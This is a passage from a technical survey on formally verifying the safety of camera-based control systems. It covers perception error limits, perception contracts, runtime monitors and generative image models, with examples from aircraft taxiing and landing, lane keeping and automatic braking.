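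Its test used a simulated Segway and an error limit of 0.2. The perception model was a kernel regression, a simpler method than a deep network, fitted to 800 images. The Segway stayed in the safe region with the new filter and left it with an ordinary one. But the largest error in the safe run was 0.201, just over the limit, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The researchers had also estimated the rates L_a, L_c and L_κ on a grid of states. When no command satisfied the filter's condition, the filter could relax it, with a large penalty. The experiment supports the design, but the theorem's premises remained unproved.

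Later work addresses some of these gaps. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tried the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera. The 2020 condition allows commands of any size, although real motors and steering have limits. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for these limits and uses conditions on the estimated state alone to prove that the true state is safe. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) construct robust controllers without knowing the size of the error in advance.

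### Object detectors assumed accurate to within ε

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and some trials may be dangerous. To prevent this, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) puts an object detector and a safety monitor between the learner and its surroundings. The detector turns each image into object positions. The monitor, derived from a machine-checked proof, uses those positions to check each proposed action and replaces any unsafe action with a random safe one.

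Their assumption about perception is that the detector reports every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and that the maximum number of such objects is known. In a one-dimensional example, a vehicle at speed v may choose acceleration a for the next T seconds only if

2B(gap − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where B is its strongest braking. At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², a vehicle that holds its speed for another 0.1 seconds needs 11 m to stop, so the monitor requires a measured gap of more than 11 m + ε.

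The general theorem guarantees that the positions the detector reports are always safe. To guarantee the same for the objects' real positions, the safety property must include a margin for ε, as it does in the one-dimensional example.

In four simple simulated environments, a standard learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training without the monitor, and none with it. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems. That is plausible for their environments, where one picture of each object and one background were enough to generate the detector's training images, but a street has far more kinds of objects, and they can block one another from view.

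### Where a fixed limit fails

A detector that misses a pedestrian reports no position for them, so there is no distance to compare with ε. An engineer could record the miss as an infinite error, but then no finite limit would hold. The monitor that Hunt and colleagues describe would check every action against the reported objects, so it might approve one that hits the pedestrian. The assumption also doesn't cover false detections, because a phantom obstacle has no true position. A vehicle that brakes hard for one may cause a collision behind it.

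Position estimates can jump in a similar way. Suppose a lane detector switches to the neighbouring lane, 3.5 m away, when the car is 1 m from the nearest training position. If the detector's error at that training position was close to zero, S must be about 3.5. With G = 1, SG is far above 1, so the smoothness theorem does not apply.

Raising ε to cover the worst error in the data can make the proof fail. In the taxiing example, ε = 20 m gives an invariant of 22 m on a taxiway that allows 8 m. The method assumes the worst error could happen at every step, even if it happens once a year. A single error of 9 m would leave the aircraft within the allowed 8 m, provided all the others stayed within 3 m. But a fixed limit of 9 m gives an invariant of 11 m, so the method cannot certify this aircraft. Limits that vary with the state, or that hold with a stated probability, can avoid some of this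 pessimism.

New surroundings are more dangerous because the proof still appears to succeed. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet behaved much the same along the whole runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft veered off completely. Tests on the first 1,300 m would have missed this. At 8 a.m. the network performed much worse under low cloud than under a clear sky, and at 2 p.m. the reverse was true, so testing in both kinds of weather could still mislead if done at only one time of day. Darkness can make an uncommon error more common than the correct answer. Watson and colleagues tested TaxiNet on images in which the aircraft was to one side of the centre-line and pointing straight ahead. In bright images, it classified 475 correctly and reported 39 as on the centre-line and turned. In dark images, it classified 125 correctly and made that same error on 765.

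Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, point out that the error on unfamiliar images can far exceed a fixed limit. In their simulations, a four-legged robot with an ordinary barrier filter hit a spherical obstacle in 2% of trials in a clear scene, but crashed in 97% of trials in fog with a cube as the obstacle. That filter had no margin for error, so the results show how badly perception degraded but not how a filter with a fixed margin would have done.

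Their alternative widens the margin when the network's estimate from an image seems uncertain. It eliminated collisions in the fog trials and in 1,000 runs of a small racing car with obstacles of unfamiliar shapes and sizes. But measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks made the margins so wide that the car got stuck in 66.3% of runs. A different measure reduced this to 3.9%, but the true distance to the obstacle then lay within the margin only 20.58% of the time. The barrier theorem requires the error to stay within the margin at all times, so it cannot explain why those runs had no collisions.

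## Letting the allowed error depend on the state

A fixed limit on perception error has to be small enough for the most dangerous state, so it is stricter than necessary everywhere else. A perception contract instead gives each true state its own set of allowed estimates. The engineer works out which estimates keep the safety proof valid in each state, fits a set within those limits to the network's behaviour, and proves the control loop safe with that set in place of the network. Finally, the engineer measures how often the real network's estimates fall inside the set.

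### How much error each position can tolerate

Take the aircraft from the worked example of a fixed limit. It steers back by half its reported distance from the centre-line, while wind pushes it sideways by up to 1 m. With x̂ for the reported distance,

x′ = x − 0.5x̂ + d,  with |d| ≤ 1.

The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre-line. Its next position is within 8 m in any permitted wind exactly when |x − 0.5x̂| ≤ 7, which means

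2x − 14 ≤ x̂ ≤ 2x + 14.

| True position x | Allowed estimates x̂ | Largest harmless error towards the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (centre-line) | −14 to 14 m | 14 m |
| 4 m to the right | −6 to 22 m | 10 m |
| 8 m to the right (edge) | 2 to 30 m | 6 m |

On the centre-line, the network's estimate can be any position on the taxiway without endangering the aircraft. At the right-hand edge, the estimate must be at least 2 m to the right of the centre-line, or the controller will steer back too weakly to overcome the wind. A fixed limit on the error has to be safe at the edge too, so the earlier calculation allowed only 6 m. The proof with a fixed limit failed for an error of 9 m, but the table's rule permits that error anywhere within 5 m of the centre-line.

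The allowed error also depends on what the engineer wants to prove. Suppose there is no wind and the aircraft must never move further from the centre-line than it already is. To the right of the line, this requires 0 ≤ x̂ ≤ 4x. At 8 m out, the network's estimate can be anywhere from 0 to 32 m. At 10 cm out, it must be between 0 and 40 cm, and on the line itself, where the aircraft is safest, it must be exactly right.

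### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map M from each true state s to a set of estimates, with two properties:

1. Conformance: h(g(s, e)) ∈ M(s) for every relevant state s and all permitted surroundings e.
2. Correctness: the closed loop stays safe when the estimate can be any member of M(s).

By the substitution theorem, the real system is then safe too. Since M(s) does not depend on e, the same set must contain the network's estimates for state s in all permitted light and weather.

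The "relevant" states are those the real system can reach. Li and colleagues argue that a very crude outer estimate of these states is enough, so the engineer doesn't need to know exactly where the aircraft can go before proving where it can go. It is also enough for the network to conform throughout the safe region. The aircraft could leave that region only by taking a step from a state inside it, where the network still conforms, and correctness rules out such a step.

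A larger M(s) captures more of the network's estimates but allows more ways for the loop to fail. An engineer can make the set as large as safety permits and then measure conformance, or choose the conformance first and look for conditions under which the loop is safe.

### Fitting the largest safe set

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, start from safety. They assume that the engineer already has an invariant I for the system with perfect perception, which standard methods can supply. A contract preserves I if no estimate it allows can take the system out of I:

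f(s, π(ŝ)) ∈ I  for every s ∈ I and every ŝ ∈ M(s).

They divide the states into cells and give each cell i a simple rule. If s now stands for just the quantities that the network estimates, such as distance and heading, then

M(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − (Aᵢs + bᵢ)‖ ≤ rᵢ }.

For each cell i, the allowed estimates form a ball of radius rᵢ around the point Aᵢs + bᵢ, where s is the true state. The matrix Aᵢ and vector bᵢ come from a linear regression of the network's estimates on the true values, so the ball's centre follows any systematic bias. An optimisation program searches all states in the cell for the smallest distance between the centre and an estimate that would break the safety invariant, and rᵢ is set just below that distance. If no estimate can break the invariant, rᵢ is infinite.

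In the taxiing example, suppose the network's estimates are on average 1 m too far left, so the ball's centre is x − 1. The lowest safe estimate is 2x − 14, which is 13 − x below the centre. The radius can therefore be 12 m for the cell from 0 to 1 m, and 5 m for the cell from 7 to 8 m. A network with a typical error of 6 m could conform well in the first cell and badly in the second.

Hsieh and colleagues call the share of estimates that fall inside the ball the precision of the contract. They measure it separately for each cell, on N test images drawn independently from a chosen distribution. If p̂ is the measured share and p the true one, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives

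p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)  with probability at least 1 − δ.

With the minimum of 300 images per cell and δ = 0.1, the true precision is at least the measured value minus 0.062. This bound is loose near 100%: if all 300 estimates fall inside, it guarantees a precision of 93.8%, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives 99.2%. The bound also applies to only one cell at a time. To make it hold for 160 cells at once, with 90% confidence, a simple correction divides δ by 160, which widens the margin from 0.062 to 0.111.

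### Lane keeping and crop rows

The first test used the simulated electric car whose controller and dynamics the group had checked in C. Its network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings, and further software converts them into the car's distance d from the lane's centre and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane's direction. The invariant requires that the tracking error √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, never increase from one step to the next. A car that starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction has a tracking error of at most 1.23. If the invariant holds, the car stays within 1.23 m of the centre, and the lane's edge is 2 m from the centre.

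Hsieh and colleagues divided these starting states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. Their images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Computing a contract took 271 seconds with 40 cells and 1,351 seconds with 160. Precision rose as the cells got smaller, because a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a short interval and one bad state shrinks the radius over a smaller area. With 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Precision also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads.

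Around the centre of the lane, however, precision was close to zero because, as the taxiing example shows, a car with no tracking error can avoid increasing it only if the estimate is exactly right. In some of these cells even the centre of the regression was an unsafe estimate, so the contract allowed no estimates. Hsieh and colleagues consider this unimportant in practice because a car in the middle of its lane and aligned with it is safe, but the original proof still does not cover those states.

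Hsieh and colleagues therefore tried a weaker invariant, which only requires the tracking error to stay below 1.27. The low-precision cells around the centre disappeared, but low precision remained in two corners of the map, where the car is far to one side and points further out. They identify these as the truly unsafe states. A low precision score can come from an unnecessarily strict requirement or from a real danger, and changing the invariant helps tell which.

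The second test used a simulated farm robot that drives between crop rows 0.76 m apart. It hits a plant if it strays more than 0.38 m from the middle, and its network becomes highly inaccurate if the robot turns by more than 30 degrees. The images came from fields of corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. The same pattern appeared with 25, 100 and 400 cells. Precision was low where the tracking error is near zero and in two corners of the map, and it improved with smaller cells. The robot has different dynamics, a different network and a different measure of tracking error, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to LaneNet.

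Hsieh and colleagues also simulated the car with LaneNet's estimates replaced by random draws from the coarsest contract. Over 50 three-second runs, the average tracking error was close to that of the real system. This is evidence that the contract describes typical behaviour, but a safety proof depends on the worst estimate the contract allows.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that synthesise such contracts and applies them to a lane-tracking car and a crop-row robot. The paper reports that the contracts generalised well to images collected while the systems were running. These images are a more relevant test than uniformly sampled ones because they show the states the vehicle actually visits.

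### Shrinking the permitted conditions until the proof succeeds

These studies fixed the range of light and road types in advance. If the network performs badly at sunset, a contract that includes sunset may be impossible to prove safe, even though the system works well for the rest of the day. Li and colleagues developed an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for the conditions under which a proof is possible.

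The algorithm begins with data. It fits the centre of each set by regression and then chooses a radius, which can vary with the state, so that a required share of the estimates falls inside. A reachability tool called Verse computes an outer bound on where the aircraft can be at each moment if its estimates obey this contract. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the bound stays inside the safe region throughout, the algorithm returns the contract and the conditions it covers.
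- If the bound lies partly outside at some moment, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and fits a new contract.
- If the bound lies wholly outside at some moment, the algorithm returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.

The engineer picks one nominal condition in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state, and the algorithm never removes that condition. Li and colleagues prove that the search ends if the contract converges to the network's actual output as the conditions narrow, and if the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin.

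The main test was an aircraft landing using a forward camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes along a 3-degree approach or abandon the landing. The conditions were the level of ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun, from about −6 to 34 degrees.

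For aircraft that started between 118 and 122 m above the ground, the algorithm found a provable set of conditions after 12 rounds. It removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed some with nearly normal light and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare kept the network from detecting the runway points. Dimmer light, between 0.4 and 0.6, was acceptable at those same sun angles, an interaction that an engineer who set separate limits on brightness and sun angle would have missed.

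In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes. Under the removed conditions, it left them in eight of ten landings. When the starting height could range from 100 to 140 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample, a set of states and conditions from which all 30 simulations violated the requirement.

The contract for the landing aircraft was meant to hold for at least 90% of estimates. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to keep the sampling error below ε with confidence 1 − δ:

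n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 34,500 samples, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. The measured share was 92.4%. This argument has a gap, because the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it then counts. The effect is probably small with 40,000 samples and a simple contract, but a separate test set would remove the doubt. The share is also an average over the whole approach, so it can hide a stretch where the network does much worse.

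A second test used a racing drone that must fly through gates in fog and dim light. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues required only 70% conformance. After 23 rounds of narrowing the conditions, they obtained a proof for a region around clear, bright conditions, where measured conformance was 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights within that region succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

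In a later version, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) require a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired behaviour, to decrease over time for every estimate the contract allows. This proves that the vehicle converges to its intended path as well as staying safe. They show that these contracts strictly generalise those of Hsieh, Astorga and their co-workers. They applied their method to automated landing with rendered images and images from Google Earth.

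An engineer can also change the controller instead of narrowing the conditions. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) uses a falsifier, a program that searches simulations for runs that violate the safety property. The method uses those runs to build a simple model of the network and its errors, designs a controller that is robust to those errors, and repeats the search. In simulated lane keeping and automatic braking, this produced controllers that kept the vehicle safe despite perception failures. The method focuses on errors that lead to accidents, which may seldom appear in tests on random images. But failing to find further violations does not prove that none exist.

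### Starting from a network that can report anything

All these methods need data from a network. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use only the controller and the dynamics to derive the weakest condition on the estimates that keeps the vehicle safe. "Weakest" means that the vehicle is safe if and only if its perception system meets the condition.

Their algorithm represents the controller and the aircraft as a finite graph, whose edges carry true states and estimates. It proceeds as follows:

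1. Add an error state, and direct every violation of the safety property to it.
2. Work backwards and mark as an error any state that leads there without a further estimate in between, since no report from the network could then prevent the violation.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of labels can lead to, and treat the merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
4. Allow every sequence that the controller and aircraft can never produce, since it can do no harm.
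5. Delete the error states. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

A coarse model of taxiing has three positions (left, centred and right) and three headings (left, straight and right), so the network has nine possible outputs. When the aircraft is on the centre-line and points straight ahead, all nine are safe for the next step. When it is right of the centre-line and points right, only an immediate left turn prevents an error. The controller makes that turn if the network outputs "centred, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" or "right, pointing right". The network can therefore misjudge the position or the heading, as long as the controller still turns left.

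Păsăreanu and colleagues extract such rules automatically and call them local specifications. An engineer can check them on single labelled images and doesn't need a video sequence. A contract of this kind demands less accuracy than requiring every estimate to be correct. If errors in position and heading are independent, TaxiNet's measured error rates imply that, in this position, it reports both correctly only 31% of the time but gives one of the three safe estimates 74% of the time. The remaining 26% of estimates would take the aircraft straight into an error state, so TaxiNet is still far from meeting the relaxed requirement.

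The condition can also serve as a monitor during operation, but the aircraft's true state is not available then. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second version that uses only the sequence of estimates. This works in their model because the starting position is known and each command has exactly one result, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the aircraft's position. With wind or an uncertain starting position, the same sequence of estimates could correspond to several true states. The monitor would have to reject a sequence if it were unsafe in any of those states, and in some systems it would reject every sequence.

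With three positions, the monitor has only 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. With 101 positions, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to confirm that the monitored system never violates the safety properties. But the monitor prevents violations by aborting the run whenever the estimates break the assumption. For both networks they tested, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network.

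### Conformance is measured on samples

Once a contract is fixed, a mathematical proof can show that the system is correct assuming the network obeys the contract, but the evidence that the network does obey it comes from samples. Suppose the network obeys the contract on 95% of images. If violations are independent, the chance that it does so on 100 consecutive images is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At ten images a second, the proof would fully cover only about one ten-second drive in 170.

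In the landing simulations, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates obeyed the contract, so each landing had an average of 14 violations. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one left the region that the reachability tool had computed. This is probably because the aircraft recovers from brief errors, but the theorem does not account for this recovery.

As with a fixed limit, an engineer would need about 300,000 independent images from real landing conditions, with no violations, to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of 1,000-step landings stay within the contract. This figure holds even if the errors within a landing are correlated, because the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Li and colleagues also assume in their conformance results that the distribution of images stays the same after deployment, and they list distribution shift as a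 limitation.

Hsieh and colleagues say that formally linking the contract to the real network is "well beyond available verification techniques". *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) calls the approach a compromise.

They argue that it is useful because it divides a hard problem into parts that engineers can work on. Hsieh cites an estimate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate the same fatality rate as human drivers. A contract replaces part of that task with a test on labelled images, which a simulator can produce in large numbers. The precision map then shows the positions and lighting in which perception is weakest, so engineers can retrain the network, change the controller or restrict the conditions of use. The rules are also simple enough for a person to read.

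Mitra and colleagues point out that a contract also has limited use on board, because looking up M(s) requires the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the map, so that it takes an estimate and returns a bound on the estimate's error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a reversed contract to correct estimates during operation.

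## Modelling the camera and the scene instead of the error

Error limits and perception contracts both take the network out of the proof. The alternative is to keep the real network h and replace only the camera g with a model ĝ, which turns a state s and some hidden variables z into an image. The estimate is then

ŝ = h(ĝ(s, z)),  with z in a set Z of permitted values.

The hidden variables represent whatever can change the image while the vehicle stays still, such as the height of the sun. A network verifier can then bound h's estimates over a range of states without anyone having to choose an error limit in advance. Engineers build ĝ either from geometry or by training it on images.

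### Computing the image from geometry

The simplest geometric model is the pinhole camera. A point X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears ℓX/Z pixels right of the image's centre and ℓY/Z pixels below it, where ℓ is the focal length measured in pixels. An 8 mm lens with pixels 15 micrometres wide has ℓ = 533. The corner of a sign 1 m to the right and 10 m ahead appears 53 pixels right of the centre. If the camera moves 10 cm to the right, the corner appears 48 pixels right of the centre.

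NNLander-VeriF, a framework for verifying aircraft that land by camera, expresses a model of the camera as a neural network. As Mitra and colleagues describe it, the framework joins this network to the one that perceives and steers, and passes the combined network to existing verifiers. The camera model has the runway's dimensions built in, so a different runway needs a new model. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues add that the model's pixels are only black or white, that its runway is a simple shape, and that the framework's "unsafe" verdicts can be false alarms.

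An earlier tool by the same group, AirVerif, keeps the camera and the scene separate. The scene is a list of coloured triangles, and the camera can be anywhere in it. Because images have finitely many pixels, many nearby camera positions give exactly the same picture. At 10 m, for example, the corner of the sign shifts by one pixel for every 1.9 cm of sideways movement. AirVerif splits the vehicle's possible positions into these image-invariant regions, runs the network once for each region, and moves the region according to the controller's output. The result is exact for that scene, and the tool needs no access to the network's weights. But every corner in the scene adds boundaries, so a scene with thousands of corners produces an enormous number of tiny regions. Mitra and colleagues report that AirVerif took about an hour on its largest scenes, which had up to 800 edges.

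### Interval images

An interval image gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values, wide enough to cover everything the camera could record from anywhere in a region. Habeeb and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. For each triangle, find the pixels it may cover and the range of its possible distances from the camera at each pixel.
2. At each pixel, discard any triangle that is certainly behind another one.
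3. Give the pixel a range that spans the colours of the remaining triangles.

In their example, a red triangle 10 to 10.5 units away certainly covers one pixel, and a green triangle is at least 20 units away, so the pixel is red. At another pixel, the red triangle may or may not be in view, so the pixel could be red, green or the white of the background. The ranges that cover those three colours also include blue and black, which the camera would never record there. The interval image is therefore sound but imprecise.

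The verifier α,β-CROWN then determines which outputs (left, straight or right) the network could give for some image within the ranges. The algorithm moves the region in each of those directions and repeats. If a path hits an object, the algorithm traces the collision back and splits the region into smaller pieces to find out whether a real run takes that path.

Habeeb and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter that follows a road, with images of 49 by 49 pixels, and on a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. They ran both tools on a desktop computer:

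| Scene | Edges | Image-invariant regions | Interval images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest road scene | 36 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Larger road scene | 636 | 28 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Road with buildings | 5,187 | no result | 48 minutes |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | no result | 36 hours |
| London streets | 95,850 | no result | 76 hours |

Interval images scale to much larger scenes, but each result covers a very small region of starting positions. In the scene with buildings, the quadcopter flew 6.5 m from a starting position somewhere in a cube 1 cm wide, and a cubic metre holds a million such cubes. In a scene with 39 edges, widening the starting cube to 3 cm changed the verdict from safe to unsafe. Five other runs, three of them over 25.5 m, ended after 20 hours without a verdict.

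The London results also depend very little on the network. In a London scene with 68,400 edges, the verifier examined 403 regions and could not rule out any direction in any of them. The quadcopter was safe whichever way it turned, so the same proof would work for a network that chose directions at random. In the larger London scene, the verifier ruled out only five directions in 397 regions. The warehouse proofs are better evidence about the network, because the verifier ruled out 81 directions in the largest one.

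These scenes have no hidden variables. Every corner has one fixed colour, nothing moves, and the camera always faces the same way. A proof for the warehouse therefore does not cover the same warehouse with a lamp out or a pallet moved.

### Deriving an error limit from a known sign

Geometry can also supply the fixed error limit that other proofs assume. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, consider a camera that looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings. They build the camera model as a network whose weights follow from the lens and the object's dimensions, with no training. It projects the corners of each polygon onto the image and then tests every pixel. For each edge, a number aᵢ is positive or negative depending on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The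 pixel is inside the polygon when all these numbers have the same sign, which is the case exactly when

|a₁| + … + |aₙ| = |a₁ + … + aₙ|.

They use the generated images to train a second network, which estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation), and then test it on a grid of poses. Their theorem limits its error in every pose s, including those between the grid points:

|h(o) − s| ≤ (δ + η)(L_g L_h + 1) + ε + L_h n.

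Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the largest possible distance between two poses with identical images. L_g limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_h limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The last term allows for noise, where n is the square root of the number of wrong pixels.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that the image changes by at most L_g times the change in pose. A black-and-white image stays the same until a pixel flips, and then it changes by at least one whole pixel, however small the movement. If the limit L_g held, any two poses closer together than 1/L_g would give identical images, and so, by a chain of small steps, would all poses in a connected region. Allowing the image to jump by up to c repairs the proof, but adds L_h c to the error limit. This c may not be small, because 100 pixels can flip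 at once when an edge of the sign lines up with a row of them, which gives c = 10.

The other quantities are also hard to obtain. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate δ from sampled poses, so the true value may be larger. A pose has six coordinates, so a grid with 20 values of each would require 64 million images.

In their tests with a real camera and a sign for slow vehicles, the corners in the generated images were within about 3 pixels of those in the camera's images at 640 by 480, and less than 1 pixel off at low resolution. They report that the pose estimates on real images agreed with the certified limit. The guarantee doesn't cover a large object in front of the sign or a change in overall lighting, since either could alter more pixels than the noise term allows.

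### Training a generator

Most scenes are too complicated to describe triangle by triangle, so other researchers train ĝ on images. Katz and colleagues did this for taxiing with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, misclassifies as real. Their generator takes as input the aircraft's position and heading, plus two hidden variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that account for differences between images taken in the same state.

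After training the generator, Katz and colleagues attached its output to the input of the network that estimates position. The combined network has four inputs instead of the image's 128 pixels, so it is much easier to verify. Akinwande and colleagues note that the original generator, with 2.76 million parameters, was still too large, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler one with 232,000 parameters to imitate it. A verifier then computed the range of steering commands for each of the 16,384 cells, allowing the hidden variables to take any permitted value.

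### Why errors build up from step to step

Computing each step separately makes the set of reachable states too large. Cai, Fan and Bak trace this to two causes in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*.

One arises within a single step. If an aircraft is 2 m from the centre-line and the estimates are correct, the controller steers by −3.24 degrees at a heading of 4 degrees and by −3.68 degrees at a heading of 5. A heading between 4 and 5 degrees therefore becomes one between 0.76 and 1.32 degrees a second later. But the earlier method computes the range of steering first and then combines it with the range of headings. It can therefore pair a heading of 5 degrees with the weaker steering meant for 4 degrees, and its result runs from 0.32 to 1.76 degrees, about two and a half times as wide. Composition avoids this by treating the generator, the network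 and the dynamics as one function, so that each heading stays linked to its own steering command.

The other cause is rounding to whole cells between steps. Cai and colleagues also studied a simulated car that must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The car's controller acts 20 times a second, and each cell covers 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 cm per step. But a car at the edge of its cell can still enter the next one, and the abstraction then allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge, where it can cross into another on the next step. The abstract car can therefore cover 0.6 m in every step, a speed of 12 m/s, although the real car has almost stopped. The rounding can also cancel the effect of braking, which may reduce the speed by as little as 0.13 m/s per step. Analysing one step at a time, Cai and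 colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even with the obstacle 60 m away.

The proposed solution, unrolling, chains several copies of the generator, network and dynamics into one large network. The analysis computes where the vehicle can be after all those steps and only then rounds the result to cells. On the taxiing problem, the region in which the aircraft finally settles covered 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with composition and 240 with composition over two steps. The aircraft, network and generator were the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analysis.

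For the braking car, unrolling two steps proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more steps took too much computation, because each step adds another copy of every network and another set of hidden variables.

Slowing the controller from 20 to 5 decisions a second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the number of cells with collisions rose by 4.4%. The slower controller is easier to verify because the car moves further between roundings. An engineer who chooses a design because its proof succeeds could therefore end up with a less safe car.

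### Hidden variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell of the same braking problem, with the same generator. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision from each of the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. They proved 3,867 more cells safe than Cai and colleagues had. Carrying bounds on the car's distance and speed forward from step to step was enough for 2,208 of these. Tightening the bounds and splitting cells into smaller pieces added 551. For another 1,105, they worked backwards from the collision states and showed that the car could not enter any state that leads to them. Unrolling, which was very important to the earlier result, decided only three cells, and they have not established why.

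They also replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model. A GAN's hidden variables have no direct physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether a range from −0.01 to 0.01 includes dusk. In their model for colour images, the only hidden variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range covers every height in it, even if the sun jumps to a different height at every step. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on images from simulated drives.

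With this model, they proved 4,677 cells safe in 550 hours of computation and found collisions from another 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still unanalysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 hours in total.

That result is for a simpler perception network than the benchmark's own. In a separate test limited to ten hours, they proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with the benchmark's 1.73-million-parameter network, which uses attention layers. A manufacturer would rather install the larger network, because its mean error was 17 cm, compared with 38 cm for the smaller one.

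### Fidelity takes the place of the error limit

All these proofs exchange an assumption about the network's errors for one about images:

g(s, e) ∈ { ĝ(s, z) : z ∈ Z }  for every state s and all surroundings e.

The model must be able to produce every image the system encounters in use. A trained generator cannot literally meet this requirement, because no real photograph will match a generated one in every pixel.

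Let M(s) be the set of estimates that the network gives for all the model's images in state s. This set is a perception contract, so by the substitution theorem, the proof holds if the network's estimate for every real image in state s lies in M(s). Generated images can look wrong as long as the network's estimates for them cover its estimates for real ones. Looking right is not enough, because tiny changes to the pixels can change the estimate.

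The published measures of fidelity compare images. According to Mitra and colleagues, Katz and colleagues provide a recall metric of how well the generator captures the space of plausible images. Recall is the right thing to measure because the proof doesn't cover images the generator can't produce, whereas unrealistic extra images only make the proof harder. But a recall score is computed from a finite set of images, so it doesn't measure whether the generator covers conditions absent from that set.

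Akinwande and colleagues compare generated images with simulator images that they kept out of training. They use the root-mean-square difference between pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score for structural similarity, for which 1 is a perfect match:

| Image model | Pixel difference | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, simplified GAN | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
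| Braking in colour, GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking in colour, world model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models are clearly better, but a difference of 0.118 is 30 of the usual 256 brightness levels. An average over pixels can also hide an important error. If a model leaves a 4 by 4 pixel obstacle out of a 32 by 32 image but reproduces the rest perfectly, and the obstacle differs from the background by half the brightness scale, the pixel difference is only 0.063, about half that of the world model.

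Akinwande and colleagues give no statistical bound on their model's fidelity, and they state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. They do plot the network's estimates for real and generated frames against the true distance, which is closer to what the proof needs. But the plot shows only the median and the middle half of the estimates, and a safety proof depends on the extremes.

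An engineer could obtain a bound by counting how often the estimate for a real image falls outside M(s). This is the same test as checking conformance to a contract, so it would need just as many independent images from the conditions of use. Mitra and colleagues describe a related method that starts from an ideal sensor model and learns realistic noise from real data. Its developers plan to add a statistical bound on the modelling error.

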